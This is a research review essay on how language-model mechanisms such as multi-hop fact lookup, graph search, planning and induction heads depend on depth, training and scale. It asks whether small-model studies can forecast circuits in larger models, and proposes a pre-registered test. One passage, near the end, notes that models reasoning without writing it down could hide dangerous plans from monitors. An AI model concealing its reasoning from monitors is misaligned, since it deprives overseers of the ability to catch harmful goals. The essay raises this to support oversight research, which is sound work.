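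A model with enough layers also needs enough training questions. In the larger of two datasets, with 500 people and 20 relations, the smallest training sets that gave more than 80% accuracy were as follows:

| Hops | Training questions | Possible questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 (smallest number tried) | 40,000 |
| 3 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 16,000,000 |

The number of training questions needed depends mainly on how many ways relations can be combined. With only one relation allowed at each of the first two hops, 20,000 four-hop questions were enough. On the smaller dataset, larger versions with up to 770 million parameters needed as many questions as GPT-2 small. But a model trained first on two-hop questions and then on three-hop ones needed only 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million.

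*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) also found that training can fail to find a procedure even when a model has enough layers to carry it out. The models were given the links of a star-shaped graph in random order and had to name the first node on the branch leading to a target. The simplest method is to trace the links back from the target. A transformer with eight layers and 1.6 million parameters learned to trace back at most three steps, and adding layers did not help. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B also managed three steps, while Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o managed five.

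Models fine-tuned on five-step graphs could solve some graphs with up to eight steps, but models fine-tuned directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. The latter models had enough layers, but their training signal was too weak, because a procedure with one wrong step scores no better than a random guess. With examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 reached seven steps. GPT-6 Astra has since followed chains of ten lookups without an error, which suggests the limit has risen, although the task was different.

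### Capacity spent on the most useful skills

A model might also lack a mechanism because it used its parameters for something more useful. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that models learn separate units of knowledge or skill, called quanta, and that each unit is either learned or not. They rank the units by how often they help to predict text, and assume that the unit of rank k helps with a share p_k of predictions:

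p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

The constant ζ(α+1) makes the shares add up to 1, and a larger α means usefulness falls faster with rank. If each unit takes C parameters, a model with N parameters has room for the first N/C units. Its average error then exceeds the lowest achievable error by an amount proportional to N^−α.

Suppose that α = 1, so that a skill's frequency falls as one over its rank squared. The rarest skill learned by a model with room for 100 skills helps with about one prediction in 16,000. For a model with room for 1,000 skills, the rarest helps with about one in 1.6 million. If researchers test only that rarer skill, they will see a sudden jump between the two models. Average error falls smoothly as skills accumulate, so it doesn't show the jump.

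The real decline is much flatter. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 in Pythia. If their theory holds, a model with ten times as many parameters would learn skills only about 12 times rarer, and it would need about 70 times as many parameters to learn skills 100 times rarer.

The theory works well on a task designed to fit it. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 versions of a puzzle, some much more common than others. In each version, the network had to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned each version abruptly above a certain size, roughly in order of frequency, while average error fell smoothly. In the Pythia models, predictions of a few tokens improve abruptly at one model size, but predictions of most tokens improve at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions depend on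 several skills. They may be right, but this makes the theory hard to refute, because both sudden and gradual improvements then count as support.

There is better evidence that models learn skills in a consistent order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks through the pretraining of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. They usually learned separate operations before tasks that combined two of them, such as forming "running" from "run" and capitalising it. A skill can therefore appear late because it depends on other skills, even if it is often useful. The original theory leaves out these dependencies.

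*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory so that both model size and the amount of distinct training text limit the number of skills a model learns. A small model trained on less text than a large one might therefore lack a skill for either reason. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adds that a model can learn a skill only if its architecture can express it. A model with too few layers could be unable to perform a long chain of lookups, however common such chains were in its training text.

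Hanna and Ameisen propose a similar explanation for planning, which they think models learn only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce their error. To plan, a model has to represent the later word and work out which earlier words suit it, and this second step differs between tasks. A circuit that uses "accountant" to choose "an" does not help it write a couplet. Each such circuit improves few predictions, so a small model may reduce its error more by using its parameters for other computations. This would explain why the Qwen-3 models plan articles at smaller sizes than they plan lines of verse, but Hanna and Ameisen did not test it by changing how often planning was useful in training.

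### Why next-token training gives little reason to plan

During pretraining, a model predicts each token from the actual preceding text, not from its own earlier predictions. This is called teacher forcing. If the text contains "is an accountant", a model that predicted "a" instead of "an" is penalised for that one word. It is then given "an" and can predict "accountant" without having planned ahead. When the same model generates text, it has to continue from its own "a".

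Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, show how this can prevent a model from learning to look ahead. They introduced the star-graph task that Xu and colleagues later adapted, but their version asked for the whole path from the centre to the target. Once the model has seen the correct first node, every later node is easy to predict, because each node on a branch has only one onward link, which the model quickly learns to copy. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues.

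Only the first node still requires looking ahead, and looking ahead is hard to learn from that node alone. If tracing the path back takes l steps and the model could learn any of c operations at each step, there are c^l possible procedures, and training does not reward one that is almost correct.

The models fitted 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new graphs with d branches they chose the right branch about one time in d, which is no better than guessing. Pretrained GPT-2 large and Mamba, which is not a transformer, both failed this way. When the researchers supplied a wrong first node, the models almost always followed that branch to its end, as expected if they had learned the cheat. Training on the reversed path, starting from the target, made the task much easier. Even models trained from scratch could then solve it, so they had the capacity for the task.

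Making the model larger does not necessarily help. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* that accuracy on two-branch graphs stayed at 50% as they added parameters and data. A 16-million-parameter model reached 100% when they trained it to predict two tokens ahead instead of one. They also tested trees that branch at every node, where the cheat does not work. There, accuracy with ordinary training improved with model size, but predicting several tokens ahead still worked better in most settings. The cheat is therefore only part of the problem. Xu and colleagues avoided it by asking for just the first node, and their models still failed on longer branches.

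Training on ordinary text does encourage some preparation for later tokens. Attention connects tokens, so an error at a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, blocked these adjustments during training and measured how much worse the models predicted text. The difference was small for models like GPT-2 but grew with size, and was no longer negligible in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. Larger models therefore seem to do more work that helps only with later tokens. This work need not be planning, since a model could store a fact for later use without choosing any future word.

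Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own text could increase the pressure to plan. A model that writes "there are" before "1 dog" has to continue from its mistake and may lose the reward. The instruction-trained models did better than the base models in their counting task, which fits this idea, but instruction training also changes many other things.

Reinforcement learning can only reward text that the model produces. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) proves, for a simple model of a parity task, that one round of training on rewarded answers amounts to next-token training with a different mix of long and short answers. By the same reasoning, rewards could make planning more common in a model that occasionally plans, but would do little to create it in a model that never does.

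### Attention design and model family

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that attention design is a better predictor than model size of how concentrated a circuit is. Each attention head in Pythia has its own keys and values, while groups of heads in Qwen2.5 share them, a design called grouped-query attention. For each of three tasks, Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until performance had fallen by 80%. The tasks were choosing the right name in a sentence with two names, continuing a repeated sequence, and recalling facts that every model in the family knew.

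| Model | Names | Repeated sequences | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Family clearly predicts these numbers better than size does. But attention design is confounded with family, since all the Pythia models use one design and all the Qwen models use the other. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The wording of the factual questions also differed between families.

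Counting shared sets of keys and values instead of heads also makes the Qwen circuits look more concentrated, because removing one set disables six or seven heads at once. If we count heads, the name task takes six or seven in Qwen and two to five in Pythia. For repeated sequences, Qwen2.5-7B could lose up to 42 heads, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B. A large gap remains only for facts.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the most important heads for names and for facts belong to the same group in the first layer. Removing this group may disrupt early processing that many tasks need, so the gap may not come from a circuit for facts.

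Venkatesh also reports that factual recall in Qwen2.5 changes abruptly between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Removing every head in the first layer lowered accuracy by 36% in the smallest model and by more than 90% in the two larger models, so the first layer becomes more important with size. The evidence that the circuit also becomes more concentrated is inconsistent. The number of removals needed in the smallest model is eight in the text but one in the results table, the same as for the larger models.

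None of this shows that attention design determines whether a mechanism exists, because a circuit spread over 50 heads can do the same job as one in a single head. Venkatesh found no working induction circuit in Pythia-160M, but Baherwani and colleagues found that all ten of their copies of that size learned to continue repeated sequences. Venkatesh's test used random tokens, which may have made it harder.

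### Matching causes to mechanisms

Depth best explains the limit on hidden hops, although training determines how close a model gets to that limit. Yao and colleagues' deeper models also had more parameters, so a better test would compare deep, narrow models with shallow, wide ones of the same total size, trained on the same questions. If depth is the cause, the deep models should follow longer chains. Looped transformers allow an even better test, because an extra pass through the same layers adds depth without adding parameters.

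Binding fits the idea that models learn the most useful skills first. Almost any text requires a reader to keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity, so even small models should learn to do this, and they do. Anticipating a noun to choose between "a" and "an" is useful much less often. Researchers could test whether this is why the smallest Qwen-3 models always write "a" by training models of that size on the same amount of text, but with many more sentences that require "an". If the models then learned to anticipate the noun, the rarity of such sentences in ordinary text would be the likely cause of the failure. If they still failed, the noun might be available only in layers after those that choose the article.

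Neither depth nor size explains why Gemma 2 9B stores a rhyme at the line break and Llama-3.1-70B does not, which leaves some difference in architecture or training between the two families. A model can also get the rhyme by attending to the last word of the line, so moving the rhyme to the line break may do little to reduce prediction error. Training the Gemma 2 9B architecture and a Llama architecture of similar size on the same text, with the same tokenizer and recipe, would help separate the effects of architecture from those of training.

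The training objective is a better candidate explanation for why a model plans a particular word and prepares the line for it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Researchers could test this by training copies of one open model further on verse, each in a different way: predicting the next token, predicting several tokens at once, or being rewarded for its own finished couplets. They would then replace the planned word in each version and check whether the words before it changed to suit the new one.

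For backtracking and checking, the experiments on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B already suggest that training explains the difference, since the two models are the same size and worked examples closed the gap between them. The new comparisons would each need several random seeds per design, because one copy of a small model can fail by chance where another succeeds.

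## Whether small-model studies can anticipate mechanisms in larger models

Small models are much easier to analyse than large ones, so it would be useful if researchers could predict what larger models will compute from the circuits in small ones. A prediction must be stated before anyone examines the larger model, and it must be one that the results could contradict. If researchers find a mechanism in a large model first and then look for it in a smaller one, finding it there can show that the two models share the mechanism, but not that anyone could have foreseen it.

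Ward and colleagues forecast how much models would be able to do without written reasoning by 2028, and GPT-6 Astra exceeded their forecast in 2026. That forecast was about behaviour, and predictions about mechanisms are rarer. Two of the most specific, one about chains of facts and the other about searching a graph, came from studies of small transformers trained from scratch.

### Facts that a model has never combined

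In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer with about 57 million parameters in its layers on 40,000 invented facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. The training data also included two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, drawn from 95% of the facts. The other 5% appeared only as single facts, so two-hop questions about those tested whether the model could combine facts it had only seen separately.

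After about 14,000 training steps, the model had fitted its training data but correctly answered at most 9% of new two-hop questions about the familiar 95%. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it answered them almost perfectly, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. On the remaining 5%, accuracy was still zero after two million steps. Larger versions learned faster but failed in the same way.

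Activation patching and the logit lens revealed a two-stage circuit in which the layers up to the fifth look up the bridge entity and the layers above look up the second fact. To memorise the training data outright, the model would have to store 40,000 single facts and about 274,000 two-hop answers. The two-stage circuit needs at most 80,000 entries, because it stores each fact once in the lower layers and once in the upper ones. Wang and colleagues think training eventually favours this circuit because it has less to store.

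The same economy explains the failure, because training rewards storing a fact in the upper layers only if some training question uses it as the second hop. For the unfamiliar 5%, the model finds the bridge but has no copy of the next fact in the upper layers. The model did succeed with unfamiliar facts when the task was to compare two entities, for example by age. It looks up both ages in parallel in the lower layers, so it needs only one copy of each.

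If this account is right, an ordinary transformer of any size should fail to combine facts it has seen only on their own, and a transformer that shares weights between layers should do better. The first prediction has some support from larger models. When Balesni and colleagues later trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts from separate documents, the models stayed at chance on questions that combined two of them. The models succeeded when one of the facts was natural. The account could also explain this if the natural fact was the second hop, because pretraining may already have put a copy of it in the upper layers. Nobody checked where those models stored the facts, so this evidence is only behavioural.

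Wang and colleagues also suggest that their circuit explains why the LLaMA-2 models showed strong signs of the first hop and weaker signs of the second. They proposed this explanation after the LLaMA-2 results were already out.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested the remedy by training four-layer transformers on an invented world of the same size, running the layers once, twice, four or eight times for each question. With one pass, the model never combined unfamiliar facts. With two passes it learned to do so after about 7,000 rounds through the training data, and with four passes after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does as much computation as four layers run twice, also never combined unfamiliar facts, although the logit lens showed the bridge in its activations. The improvement therefore came from sharing the weights rather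 than from extra depth alone.

This prediction was stated in advance and then confirmed, but only in another small model trained on the same kind of data. One researcher, Huan Sun, worked on both studies, and Wang and colleagues had already reported that a form of weight sharing helped.

GPT-6 Astra does not clearly confirm the small-model result at full size. It is still unclear whether looping explains Astra's better hidden reasoning, and the tests of Astra used natural facts, which pretraining may have combined with others many times. Kohli and colleagues found that their looped models could follow longer chains than any in their training if they ran for more passes, until too many passes made the answers worse. According to a comment by Greenblatt in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, OpenAI's public statement about depth leaves open whether Astra's number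 of passes is adjustable. If it is, OpenAI could run a sharper test by checking whether the number of hops Astra can manage rises and then falls in the same way as the passes increase.

### The forecast that scale would not bring search

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) made a bolder prediction. The researchers gave small transformers a list of links between numbered nodes and had them predict the next node on a path from a start to a goal. In one example, links lead from 8 to 3 and 4, from 3 to 6, and from 4 to 1. To get from 8 to 6, the model has to choose 3, which it can determine only by looking two steps ahead.

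Random graphs rarely require much looking ahead, so the researchers built training graphs in which shortcuts did not help and long searches were as common as short ones. A six-layer model trained on 883 million of these examples chose correctly at least 96% of the time, whether it had to look one step ahead or 20.

The researchers also worked out how it did this. The activation at each node holds a set of nodes reachable from it. In each layer, attention merges this set with the set of a node at its edge, so the distance covered can double from layer to layer. They could trace this procedure in 92 to 99% of test examples, compared with at most 5% for an untrained model.

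Saparov and colleagues found that as graphs grew, fewer of 14 random seeds produced a transformer of fixed size that learned to search them. Among models with 0.9 to 60.4 million parameters, trained on graphs of up to 31 nodes, they found no pattern relating model size to the amount of training needed. When models wrote out their search step by step, larger ones learned from fewer examples but needed more computation overall, and models still struggled with bigger graphs. The researchers inferred that future transformers would not solve search with standard training, but allowed that much larger models, other training methods or looped transformers might.

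Later that year, Saparov and four other researchers tested reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's o3-mini found a valid path in 99% of the hard problems in an existing benchmark and DeepSeek-R1 in 96%, compared with 75% for GPT-4o. However, those problems require looking less than two steps ahead on average. On new graphs that required looking 2 to 800 steps ahead, accuracy fell abruptly once the search became long enough. Most of the real-world graphs and proofs the researchers examined were within the range the models could handle.

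Models have improved since. GPT-5.4 could look further ahead without written reasoning than GPT-4o, and GPT-6 Astra is very good at exploring in practice. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to discover by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes and 99.9% when its reasoning was preserved between requests. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) reports a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

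None of this strictly refutes Saparov and colleagues. Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, which is not the standard training Saparov and colleagues meant, and Astra may be looped. The games also differ from their task, which puts the whole graph in the prompt. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most theory of search in transformers deals with static problems of that kind. Running Astra on the graphs that o3-mini failed on, with and without written reasoning, would be a fairer check. Still, anyone who concluded from the small transformers that large models would remain poor at search was proved wrong within two years.

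The part of the study that dealt with a mechanism has aged better. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a transformer with k layers, for k of at least 3, can carry out a search that looks ahead

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. That is 33 steps for eight layers and 513 for twelve, and it grows by the same kind of doubling that Saparov and colleagues found. They also prove that a two-layer transformer can learn to write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another, if its training examples are well chosen. The architecture therefore allows long searches, and the small models failed at learning them. Learning depends on data and training methods, which developers change with every generation of models, so a trend across sizes under one training recipe is a weak basis for a forecast.

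Saparov and colleagues also suggest that larger models might use the same procedure for general reasoning. If they do, the activations at a stated fact should encode a set of facts that follow from it. Researchers could test this in an open model by patching the activations that encode this set and checking whether the next step of a proof changes.

### Mechanisms that small and large models share

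The best precedent for learning about large models from small ones is the induction head, which researchers first described in two-layer models. Olsson and colleagues later examined 34 transformers of different sizes, as Kendiukhov (2025) describes in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. At the same time, the benefit of using earlier context to predict later tokens rose from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4, and the final level was similar across model sizes.

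Researchers also found features for the bridge entity in two-hop questions in both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-2-2B. Someone who had studied only Gemma-2-2B could have guessed the outline of Claude's circuit, but not how much of the answer comes from the direct link between Dallas and Austin. Finding these features does not by itself show that Gemma-2-2B has a counterpart to Claude's circuit, and the closest evidence from an intervention comes from a different model, Gemma-3-4B. Anthropic has not published Claude's size, so nobody outside the company knows how far apart the two models are in scale.

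Small models can also contain part of a mechanism that works fully only in a larger or further-trained model. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 models have weak features for a planned noun, and the base version of Llama 3.1 8B has the direction that makes its distilled version backtrack. If mechanisms generally develop from such parts, careful study of small models should reveal many of these mechanisms early.

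### How much of this is hindsight

In most of these cases, researchers already knew what they were looking for.

| Mechanism or claim | Where researchers found it first | Where they looked next | Stated before the later result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Two-layer transformers | 34 transformers of various sizes | The circuit yes, its timing no |
| Two-stage fact lookup | First hop in LLaMA-2, full circuit in a 57M transformer | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma-2-2B | In outline |
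| Unfamiliar facts do not combine | 57M transformer | Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o | Yes, and it held |
| Shared weights solve this | 57M transformer | Small looped transformers | Yes, and it held |
| Scale does not bring search | Transformers up to 60M | Reasoning models | Yes, but a poor guide |
| A planned word shapes the words before it | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Qwen-3, 0.6–14B | No |
| A direction that triggers backtracking | Distilled Llama 8B | Its base model | No |

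Researchers found planning in Claude first, without expecting to, and only later in smaller models. Hanna and Ameisen based their definition of planning on the Claude study and took the couplet task from it. Finding the backtracking direction also depended on hindsight, because researchers found it in the base model by feeding that model text from the reasoning model, with the changes of course already marked. Without that text, they would have had no reason to single out this direction from the many others.

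Rhyming is the hardest case to extrapolate from small models. The probe signal at the line break grew with model size in three model families, but only Gemma-3-27B, of the models in that comparison, used it. Interventions on the smaller Gemma-3 models could not have predicted this either, because replacing the activations at the line break had almost no effect in them.

Those who think anticipation is possible can reply that this history shows how people happened to work, not what small models contain. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 had its noun features whether or not anyone had studied Claude. Amplifying them made the model write "an" more often, so a researcher could have measured this effect and predicted that it would occur in a larger model without amplification. In the rhyming case, the older and smaller Gemma 2 9B does use the line break, so studying it might have helped, though it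 would also have wrongly suggested that Gemma-3-12B does the same.

Sceptics reasonably object that small models have many weak features, and that researchers who pick out the ones that later became important are selecting with hindsight. To know whether a weak feature predicts a strong mechanism, researchers must also count the weak features that never became important, and none of these studies did. So far, small models have been a fair guide to general-purpose circuits, such as those that copy a sequence or look up a fact, but a poor guide to which of several workable methods a particular large model will use.

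### When a finding in one model supports a claim about another

Counting how often small-model studies anticipate mechanisms in larger models requires a definition of when two models have the same mechanism. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five respects in which mechanisms can correspond and tests some of them on attention heads that attend to the previous token. These heads are a natural choice because they supply the first step of the induction circuit.

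Trott used nine copies each of Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, which differed within each size only in their random seed. For 16 checkpoints of each copy, Trott ran the model on English stories and measured how much attention each head h pays, on average, to the token just before the current one:

R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ A_h(i, i − 1)

The sum runs from the second token of a sentence to the last, n is the number of tokens, and A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of the head's attention from token i that goes to the previous token.

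| Respect | What the two models would have in common | Result in Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The components do the same job | Similar attention patterns, but no test of their effect on the output |
| Development | The mechanism forms at a similar point in training | Strong agreement |
| Position | It is in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | Limited agreement |
| Relations | It connects to the same other components | No test |
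| Configuration | It has a similar location or shape among the weights | No test |

In all four sizes of Pythia model, strong previous-token attention appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the copies accounted for 95% of the variation. Larger models developed previous-token heads slightly earlier and more steeply, and their strongest heads reached a higher peak. The layer in which the heads formed was much less predictable. Even among copies of the 14-million-parameter model, it was layer 3 in some and layer 4 in others. A researcher could therefore use a small Pythia model to predict when such a head will form in a larger one, but not in which layer.

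Trott's only strict requirement for a correspondence is that the mechanisms have the same function, with other kinds of agreement as additional support. By that standard, the experiment did not fully establish a correspondence, because it measured where the heads attend and not how they contribute to the model's predictions. Trott acknowledges this and describes the heads as an easy case, reasoning that if findings do not carry over here, they are unlikely to carry over for anything more complex.

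Every model in the experiment developed these heads, which is a more serious limitation for forecasting because the results cannot show whether small models can be used to predict a mechanism they lack. Trott suggests that mechanisms are likely to carry over if they work directly on sequences of tokens and clearly help predict the next one. Induction heads meet both conditions. Holding a rhyme at the line break probably does not meet the second, which may be why model families differ so much in whether they do it.

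One objection to using small models to predict circuits in larger ones is that automated tools may soon map the circuits of any new model, making prediction unnecessary. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory of what makes two models alike to make sense of those maps.

### A fair test of forecasting

Whether small-model studies can anticipate mechanisms in larger models matters for checking what goals an advanced AI system is pursuing. Ward and colleagues warn that if models can reason extensively without writing it down, people who monitor them could not easily understand their motivations or catch dangerous plans. An inspector would then have to rely on the models' activations, using tools that researchers developed mostly on smaller models. If small-model studies reliably predict the mechanisms in a larger model, the inspector can prepare the right tests before that model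 exists. If they don't, finding nothing shows only that known mechanisms are absent, and the system could still represent a goal in a form that nobody has thought to look for. Kendiukhov recommends watching for precursors of unsafe behaviour during training, but this also depends on knowing in advance what a precursor looks like.

A fair test would need a model family whose largest member nobody has yet examined.

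| Part of the test | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Sizes studied | 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, with five random seeds each |
| Size tested | 30 billion parameters, with the same data, tokenizer and design |
| Prediction registered | For each of at least 20 mechanisms: the prompts, the intervention, the expected relative depth and effect, and the probability that the effect will exceed a stated threshold |
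| Rival forecasts | One based only on the small models' test scores, and one that assumes the effect will be the same as at 3 billion parameters |
| Criteria for success | A better average score than both rivals, and at least half of the mechanisms that an independent team finds in the large model already on the list |

The forecasters would have to publish the whole list before anyone examined the large model, including weak mechanisms that they expect to stay weak. This would supply the missing count of features that never develop into anything significant. Mechanisms already known from other large models should be scored separately, because finding them again means recognizing them rather than predicting them. A second team would carry out the interventions, using random directions of the same strength as a control.

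A simple score for these forecasts is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the effect exceeds the threshold and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If a forecaster had seen only the three smaller Gemma-3 models and given a 5% chance that the line break would control the rhyme in more than 30% of cases at 27 billion parameters, the forecast would have scored 0.90. An 80% chance that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 would reliably write "an" would have scored 0.04.

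Accurate forecasts would not be enough to show that small-model studies can anticipate mechanisms in larger models, since forecasters could fill the list with safe predictions such as induction heads. The independent team would therefore explore the large model without seeing the list. If most of the mechanisms it found were missing from the list, the small-model studies would have failed to anticipate them, however accurate the forecasts were.

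A cheaper trial could begin with the prediction about unfamiliar facts. Researchers would take a looped and an ordinary pretrained model of similar size and train both on invented facts in separate documents, along with two-hop questions about only some of those facts. They would keep training well after both models know the single facts, because the small transformers needed that extra training. If Wang and colleagues are right, only the looped model will learn to combine the remaining facts. The researchers could then replace one bridge entity with another in its activations to check that it gets the answer by the predicted route.
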